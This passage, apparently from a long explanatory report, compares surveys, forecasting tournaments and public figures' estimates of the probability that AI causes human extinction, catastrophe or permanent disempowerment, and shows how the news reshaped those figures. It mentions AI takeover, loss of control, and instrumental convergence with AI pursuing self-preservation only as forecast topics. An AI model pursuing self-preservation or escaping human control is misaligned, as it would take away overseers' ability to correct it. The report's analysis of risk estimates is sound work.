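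The broad count includes some people who may not fear a catastrophe. For example, one answer under "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the full range of human abilities). The count also leaves out some people who may fear a catastrophe, because someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic would probably be under "malicious use".

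The separate category for disempowerment matters most when comparing UCL's results with those of AI Impacts, which asks about extinction and severe disempowerment together. A researcher who fears that humans will permanently lose control to machines has reason to give AI Impacts a high probability, but might not be counted in UCL's 3%.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. Yet in her title she asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey question was about people's single greatest worry, so the responses can't support that answer.

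### Why a top worry is not a probability

A person's top worry shows how they rank their worries, not how likely they think each one is. One researcher might put the chance of mass unemployment at 90% and the chance of extinction at 10%, and name unemployment as the top worry. Another might put extinction at 1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad. Only the second would count towards the 3%, although the first gave extinction a probability ten times as high.

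The mismatch could be very large. Suppose the UCL respondents had the same views as the people who answered AI Impacts' general wording, 47% of whom gave a probability of at least 10%. Even if everyone in UCL's existential-risk category was among that 47%, about 93% of the people who gave at least 10% would have named a different top worry. With the broad count of 12%, the share would still be about three quarters.

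Another part of the UCL survey shows the same effect. When researchers selected negative impacts of AI from a list, their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet only 4.0% of the written answers were about privacy, 1.2% about security and 0.9% about fraud, though some answers about crime presumably went under "malicious use". The share of written answers about a risk therefore doesn't measure how many researchers worry about it, so it is a mistake to conclude that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction.

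The low figure is still hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts answers if those are taken at face value. A 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, and few of the other worries on UCL's list come close. If people believed their own 10% and ranked dangers by expected loss, nearly all of them would name extinction. Perhaps they rank dangers by how soon they will arrive, or by what they see in their own work. Many people who typed "10%" may also have had little confidence in it. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because the same people didn't answer both questions in either survey.

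### What the UCL team concludes

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and they want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The ranking of worries gives some support to their description of researchers but much less to their advice, because a danger that few people name first may still deserve a lot of policy attention if it is bad enough.

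Other answers also complicate the claim that AI researchers see AI as normal technology. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly modest in mind, but the result is still surprising. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so).

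The team also criticizes the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for leaving no room for other concerns. The second complaint is fair, since someone who has to give a probability of extinction can't reply that bias matters more. But the team's claim that the survey reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty is harder to accept, because the published answers show how widely researchers disagree about the probability. The UCL question instead shows diversity in what people worry about, but doesn't measure how likely they think any of it is.

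O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results. Respondents will have understood the terms in different ways, and people who find such questions interesting were probably more likely to reply. The survey was available only in English, and more than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, although companies do a growing share of AI research.

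Opponents of regulation could also quote the survey's finding that only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks. Some of that 87% may still consider the risks large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

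### Concerned, but not convinced

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table has 77%). That number is clearly useful to supporters of regulation, but 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

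Since 77% and 43% add to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, assuming the same people rated both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who considers a 99% chance of doom ridiculous may think a 1% chance deserves serious work. Neither statement specifies an event, a deadline or a probability, so people with very different estimates can agree with either.

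The sample was small, with 111 responses from the 1,090 people Field emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme. The margin of error on the 77% figure is about eight percentage points, without accounting for any differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

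The safety researchers can't account for the high level of concern, because they were only 9% of the sample. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, about 75% of everyone else must have agreed too. But the groups differed widely on whether the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety average probably comes from just seven people, since all nine of that group's averages are multiples of one-seventh.

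Field also tested whether the experts knew basic AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the results table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it contradicts the table, and the 63% is the safer figure to quote.

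The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better explanations would help. Concern could also come before familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering concepts. A supporter of regulation could therefore use the survey to argue that sceptics haven't studied the risks, and an opponent could use it to argue that worried experts know less about the technology.

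### More than half want to slow or stop

Surveys also ask researchers about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The report appeared in November 2026, much later than the UCL and AI Impacts answers.

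"Slowing or stopping" covers both people who want a more cautious pace and people who want a halt, so quoting the result as majority support for a ban would be wrong. The result also can't be converted into a catastrophe probability. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might want to slow down because the loss would be so great, or because of a different worry such as unemployment. Another who puts it at 20% might oppose slowing down for fear that a less careful country would take the lead. As with the older surveys, how well the result represents the profession depends on the sponsor, the sample and the exact wording.

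The UCL survey also included a question about the pace of development, but it is hard to compare with this one. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and a researcher happy with the present pace could disagree with that statement and also oppose slowing down.

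## Forecasts from superforecasters, AI experts and AI safety specialists

The AI Impacts surveys collected quick guesses. Forecasting projects ask people to spend much longer on the problem and define the event and deadline carefully. That removes a lot of the vagueness but hasn't produced agreement. The medians from the two largest projects range from 0.0001% to 70%, and both extremes come from superforecasters.

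### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, and their median extinction forecast comes from 29 people. A summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts.

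Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Karger thought some of the exchanges were excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

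The organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful, and set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Because a prize for accuracy about 2100 would not motivate participants, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts will say. But participants gave their own beliefs about 2100 separately, with no reward for accuracy, and the published medians come mainly from those answers. Hadshar lists incentives as an advantage of the tournament over ordinary surveys, but they applied at most indirectly to its best-known figures.

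### 0.38%, 3% and the numbers next to them

These are the median chances that AI causes each event, from the final forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
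| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

"Extinction" here includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "global catastrophe" again means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but their median for a global catastrophe is less than six times as high. In percentage points, the gap is wider for catastrophe, at nearly 10 points compared with 2.6 for extinction. Karger says ratios matter for expected loss, while percentage points matter to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed level such as 5%. Both groups' medians for extinction are already below 5%, but for catastrophe only the superforecasters' median is.

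Participants thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Some argued that killing almost everyone would be very hard, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. The main questions didn't cover disempowerment, so a future in which machines permanently rule billions of living people would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe. The experts' 3% therefore isn't directly comparable with the median of 5% from AI Impacts, whose question included disempowerment.

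The ranking of two risks can depend on whether forecasters are asked about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). An opponent of regulation could accurately quote the first comparison, and a supporter could accurately quote the second.

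The forecasts also depend on the stage of the tournament they come from. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the experts had halved their figure to 3% and the superforecasters had lowered theirs slightly. Karger isn't sure whether persuasion or the news caused this, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for confirming evidence when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others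 were.

Figures for AI are also easy to confuse with figures for all causes combined. The tournament's median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Karger gave the correct figures for AI earlier in the interview, but later recalled these two numbers as the forecasts for extinction caused by AI.

A similar confusion affects the tournament's conditional forecasts. In a follow-up survey that told participants to assume artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports this as a rise from the 0.225% that the same people had given before, and reports a rise from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. But the earlier figures were for extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without mentioning AI as the cause. The two groups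 had already given 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause without the assumption, so the broader question could explain the whole increase.

### Were the experts already worried?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of this movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Critics therefore suspect that the organisers recruited people who already believed in the danger. Karger concedes that the experts were a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project and don't represent any wider profession.

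The 42% covers all 80 experts, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, so the share among the 29 behind the 3% could be higher or lower. Karger defends the figures mainly by pointing out that they resemble earlier expert estimates. AI Impacts, which found participants through conference papers and not through effective altruism, got a median of 5% in 2022 for a somewhat broader event. However, the tournament's organisers had given participants a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so the resemblance may partly come from people staying close to numbers they had just read.

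Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggests that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong. If others stayed away for the same reason, the 0.38% figure is too high for superforecasters in general.

### What the superforecasters' record covers

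Superforecasters earned the title by predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than a year or two ahead, and nobody has tested them on events many decades away. Forecasts of very unlikely events are also hard to test, because if a disaster doesn't happen, the person who said 1% and the person who said one in a million both look right. Karger warns that the true probability may not lie between the two groups' figures.

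Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

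The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also more reliable about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes, and participants who did well on those questions were about as worried about the long-run risks as those who did badly.

Hadshar also gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring. These medians for extinction by 2100 are lower, at 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. "The best-scoring AI experts put the risk at 0.24%" would be accurate, but it would describe only five people. Reciprocal scoring also measures only how well people predict each other's answers. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know each other.

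### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The worried participants were recommended by people who already took the risk seriously, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

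Before eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. The discussion brought them only slightly closer. The organisers selected the two groups for their disagreement, so neither figure represents experts or superforecasters as a whole.

The gap narrowed to 10 percentage points when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and also counted disasters that at least halve the population and badly reduce people's wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Karger takes this to mean that the two sides mainly disagree about when AI becomes dangerous. That seems plausible, but the organisers changed the event as well as the deadline, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Anyone who quotes these sceptics' 0.1% as proof that they see no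 real danger leaves out their 30% estimate for the longer period and wider set of outcomes.

### One panel, two speeds of progress

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same pool of people repeatedly. Its "experts" are a broader group than the tournament's. The 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. If later waves had a similar mix, fewer than a quarter of their "AI experts" were computer scientists.

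Wave 9, the survey of May and June 2026, has separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years if it is rapid.

The highest of these figures is 125 times the lowest. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the lowest figure, 0.08%, by 25, and assuming rapid instead of slow progress multiplies the result by 5. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as "roughly 5x", which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the effect for 2030 is 12.5x.

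The panel has also estimated how likely the scenarios are. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because the scenario percentages come from an earlier wave. They are also predictions of what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, which isn't quite the same as a probability.

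In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave the same catastrophe an unconditional 12% probability of happening by 2100. Comparing the two projects doesn't show that experts have become less worried since then, because the projects recruited different kinds of experts and none of these figures show whether any individual changed their mind.

The median LEAP expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. That figure includes pandemics and nuclear wars that have nothing to do with AI.

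### When $100 billion is enough

LEAP's highest figures, 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters, are for a "major harm event" by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A global catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The financial threshold isn't very high either. If AI progress is rapid, the same experts expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 alone, though not from a single event.

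The panel also gave a 50% chance that the major harm event would happen by 2035, assuming that it happens by 2050. Quoting this as "Experts see a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035" would leave out that assumption. Multiplying the 50% by the experts' 62% chance of the event happening by 2050 gives about a 31% chance that it happens by 2035.

Definitions of "catastrophic" can differ just as much. In June 2026, the month Wave 9 closed, MIT researchers published a study of 272 AI experts. IDM reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. LEAP's median for a global catastrophe by 2030 was at most 1%, even with rapid progress. The main difference is probably the event being forecast. MIT FutureTech's severity scale classes $100 billion in damage, a global collapse of democracy or more than a million deaths as catastrophic. The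 method differs too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's views in between. An article that quoted "over 10% by 2030" without the definition of "catastrophic" would mislead readers about what the experts expect.

### Safety leaders and a lecture audience

Two groups surveyed in early 2026 gave much higher figures, largely because of how people came to be in them.

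Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, agreed to the publication of their estimates of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

A high figure from this group is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The figure is good evidence of what leading AI safety specialists believe, but weak evidence that they are right. One critic complained that the invitations favoured people close to the effective altruism movement. Another listed groups that a fair sample would need to include, among them campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. The campaigners would probably have raised the median, and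 the researchers would probably have lowered it.

The summit question doesn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technology more generally, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. It would therefore be wrong to report the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI wipes out humanity", because the answers include causes other than AI and outcomes other than extinction.

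The second group attended a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the lecture. The median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

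The question copied AI Impacts' general wording, to which the median researcher had answered 5% in 2023, but Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their figures therefore apply to a world with little regulation, and overstate the overall risk if the respondents expected governments to step in. The respondents had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so they may already have been more worried about AI than most people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems, and add that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give a higher answer.

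The abstract gives the median after the event as 70%, which is the midpoint of "60–80%", one of the seven ranges people could choose. These ranges exaggerate the change. The median moved up by a whole range, which looks like 20 percentage points, but the mean rose by about 6 points and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject giving a higher answer afterwards and none a lower one. Among the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them.

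### The medians side by side

"Catastrophe" in this table means a global catastrophe caused by AI. The year is when people gave their answers.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Condition | Median | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% | 2022 |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% | 2022 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2100 | None | 2.13% | 2022 |
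| Tournament AI experts | Catastrophe | 2100 | None | 12% | 2022 |
| 11 chosen sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.1% | 2023 |
| 11 chosen worried participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | None | 25% | 2023 |
| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2030 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2050 | Slow progress | 1% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% | 2026 |
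| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2030 | Rapid progress | 1% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2050 | Rapid progress | 5% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Catastrophe | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | 2050 | None | 62% | 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | 2050 | None | 70% | 2026 |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% | 2026 |
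| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | Companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 2026 |
| Harvard audience, after the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | Companies largely unimpeded | 60–80% | 2026 |

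## Estimates by named people, and the warning of September 2026

Many news stories quote one well-known person instead of a survey or panel. A name makes a number more persuasive, but people usually give these estimates in interviews or social media posts, where nobody makes them define the event or specify a time frame.

### Five well-known estimates

Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel laureate whom journalists often call a "godfather of AI". Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk runs X, Tesla and SpaceX. The table gives common versions of their estimates and those of Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

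| Person | Common figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years, or none | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Elon Musk | 20% | AI destroys humanity | None | None |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes us out | None | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Everyone on Earth dies | None | Someone builds superhuman AI |

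Hinton has given several figures. In June 2024 he gave two in one session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, so anyone who quotes only one of them is choosing between the two. Wikipedia's list of estimates labels over 50% his "independent impression" and 10–20% his "all-things-considered" view, which makes allowance for people who disagree with him.

Hinton's 10–20% is the estimate people usually repeat, with varying deadlines. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives no deadline. Hinton repeated the range on CNN in August 2026, but Scribner reports that he also called any such estimate "a wild guess". A month later he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was not unreasonable, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back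 an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The number in the news that week was an estimate for the next ten years. If Hinton was accepting that deadline too, he had become more worried, because a 10% risk in each of three decades comes to 27% over thirty years, which is above his usual range.

Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could describe a disaster well short of extinction. A year later, Axios put this figure beside Hinton's estimate for extinction as if both men had answered the same question. Scribner and Wikipedia's list give Amodei's range as 10–25%, although the headline of the article Wikipedia cites gives only 25%. The two figures probably come from different occasions.

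People usually quote the top of a range for Musk. A June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's list on PrivacyTools and the table Shendruk published in September 2026 both give his estimate as 10–30%, but Wikipedia's editors have since changed his entry to 10–20%. They cite a 2024 Business Insider article whose headline says Musk sees a possible 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, "but we should do it anyway". A supporter of regulation who quotes the 20% as an insider's admission leaves out that Musk wanted to go ahead.

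The "below 0.01%" that Wikipedia lists for LeCun seems to be someone else's conversion of a comparison. A note on the list gives his view as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", with no percentage or time period. His 2026 comparison, that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, allows a much higher probability. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, which is 400 times the 0.01% on the list. By that standard, LeCun's newer remark means only "well below 4%".

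Yudkowsky's estimates assume that someone builds a superhumanly smart AI, a condition that a percentage quoted alone omits. In March 2023, he called everyone's death the "most likely result" of building one, as quoted in Improve the News' *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* Someone who put that risk at 95%, but saw a one-in-three chance that governments would prevent such an AI from being built, would put the overall risk at about 63%.

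### What the lists disclose

By November 2026, Wikipedia's list gave p(doom) figures for 39 people in a single column, though its notes show that the figures cover different outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, is listed at 50%. That figure is for any way in which humanity "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction and an AI takeover at only about 20% each.

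Some entries aren't estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. He had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, assuming powerful AI arrives soon, below 10% or above 90%, because he found such views overconfident. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are both listed at ">0%". Altman's entry stands for "big enough to take seriously", but ">0%" also covers a risk of one in a billion.

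The dates can also mislead. The estimate of 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is dated 23 May 2025, but he gave it in an online interview in May 2011. The later date is when a Wikipedia editor looked it up. Toby Ord published his estimate of 10% in 2020, but it is listed under the date of a 2023 news article. A reader who used the date column to see how opinion had changed would count Legg's 14-year-old guess as recent.

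The campaign group PauseAI is more open about these problems. It warns in the introduction to its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon. Its notes add the AI Impacts survey's medians, 5–10%, to the entry for the survey's mean, and the tournament experts' 3% and 12% to the superforecasters' entry. In one note, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, explains that the 60% chance he gives to avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause", so his estimate is partly a forecast of his own campaign's success.

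The layout is less neutral than the notes. In a test version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* from November 2024, the entries ran from lowest to highest, starting with LeCun. By May 2026 PauseAI had reversed the order and added everyday dangers, and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette now appears between Amodei and Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The comparison makes the size of the numbers easy to grasp, but it also makes them seem more certain than they are. The risk in Russian roulette is 17% because the revolver has one bullet in six chambers, while nobody can inspect the mechanism behind Amodei's figure in the same way.

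AI Impacts keeps a list that separates different claims by recording the event for each estimate and, where the person gave one, a deadline. Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and, in a separate entry, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. Nate Soares gives a 77% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. A journalist could quote any of these entries on its own and the claim would still be meaningful.

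### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He didn't give a probability, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

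Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the same discussion, he called the risk from existing models low and said he worried about future systems that improve themselves.

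A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Within a day, the three had given three deadlines for two events, but only Hubinger had given a probability. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" ran to September 2036. Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI *could* kill everyone, which is compatible with any probability above zero, and "I personally" for the 10% estimate.

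Coxon's post soon had more than 150 million views. Some researchers backed the warning, and Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. Others rejected it. The Next Web reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop". It also reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans, although he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. Politicians in Washington also took up the warning, and some used it to argue for new laws.

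### How the figure changed in the news

Several reporters repeated Hubinger's estimate accurately. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both "over 10%" and the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote of "better than one in 10 odds" within a decade and pointed out that this was a personal estimate. But Fox Business gave McGreevy's page the browser title "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". This title omits the deadline, and "admits" makes an opinion sound like a fact that Hubinger had been hiding.

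Headline writers often dropped the deadline. CBS News left it out of both the headline and the summary of *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Slashdot left it out of the headline *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), although the BBC report reproduced below the headline includes it. The San Diego radio station KOGO replaced both the number and the deadline with "soon" in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026).

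Other writers shortened the deadline, probably because "within the next decade" and "by the end of the decade" sound alike. Axios merged Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings into one that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under its headline but "within the next decade" in its first sentence. Shendruk's "by 2030" is a more precise form of the same mistake. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the earlier deadline more than doubles the risk Hubinger described. His own figure for 2030 may be lower still, since he considers the present risk low.

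The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changes Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%". The article's opening sentence adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. With that condition, the 10% applies only if safeguards fail or never arrive, and a reader could conclude that Hubinger thinks good safeguards would remove the danger.

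News coverage also attributed the estimate to more people. The News International's headline uses the plural "researchers", and Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, attributes the warning to people in the AI industry generally. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, similarly counts Christiano as a supporter of that warning, but quotes him as fearing "loss of control". In a fuller statement, Christiano made a conditional forecast about most people, not everyone. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result.

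Some accounts weakened the warning. Scribner reduced "more than 10%" to a "non-zero chance", which hardly anyone would dispute. The Associated Press story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) has no percentage and doesn't name Hubinger, mentioning only two Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon. Its headline strengthens Coxon's credentials by implying that he spent three years at Anthropic, though he told Axios that he had been there for roughly four months.

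Most of these changes made the claim more alarming, but they don't look coordinated. Fox Business and CBS News have different audiences, and both left out the deadline where they had the least space. Critics of the estimate often quoted it more carefully than the headlines did. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), for example, gives the event, the "greater than" and the deadline before arguing that Hubinger should never have published a number.

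### What an insider's number can show

Hubinger's post is good evidence that a well-informed insider is worried. He works on the problem every day, and he criticised his own employer's readiness a few weeks before its planned stock market listing, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Sceptics see such warnings as marketing because they imply that the product is very powerful. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for Coxon, who gave up equity that would have vested two months later. But a sincere person can still misjudge the probability of catastrophe.

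Gold objects that most people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This objection seems right about the number. Hubinger can support it only with arguments and his observations of the models, whereas an engineer can base a jet engine's failure rate on tests and flight hours. The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that forecasters have any special knowledge on this question.

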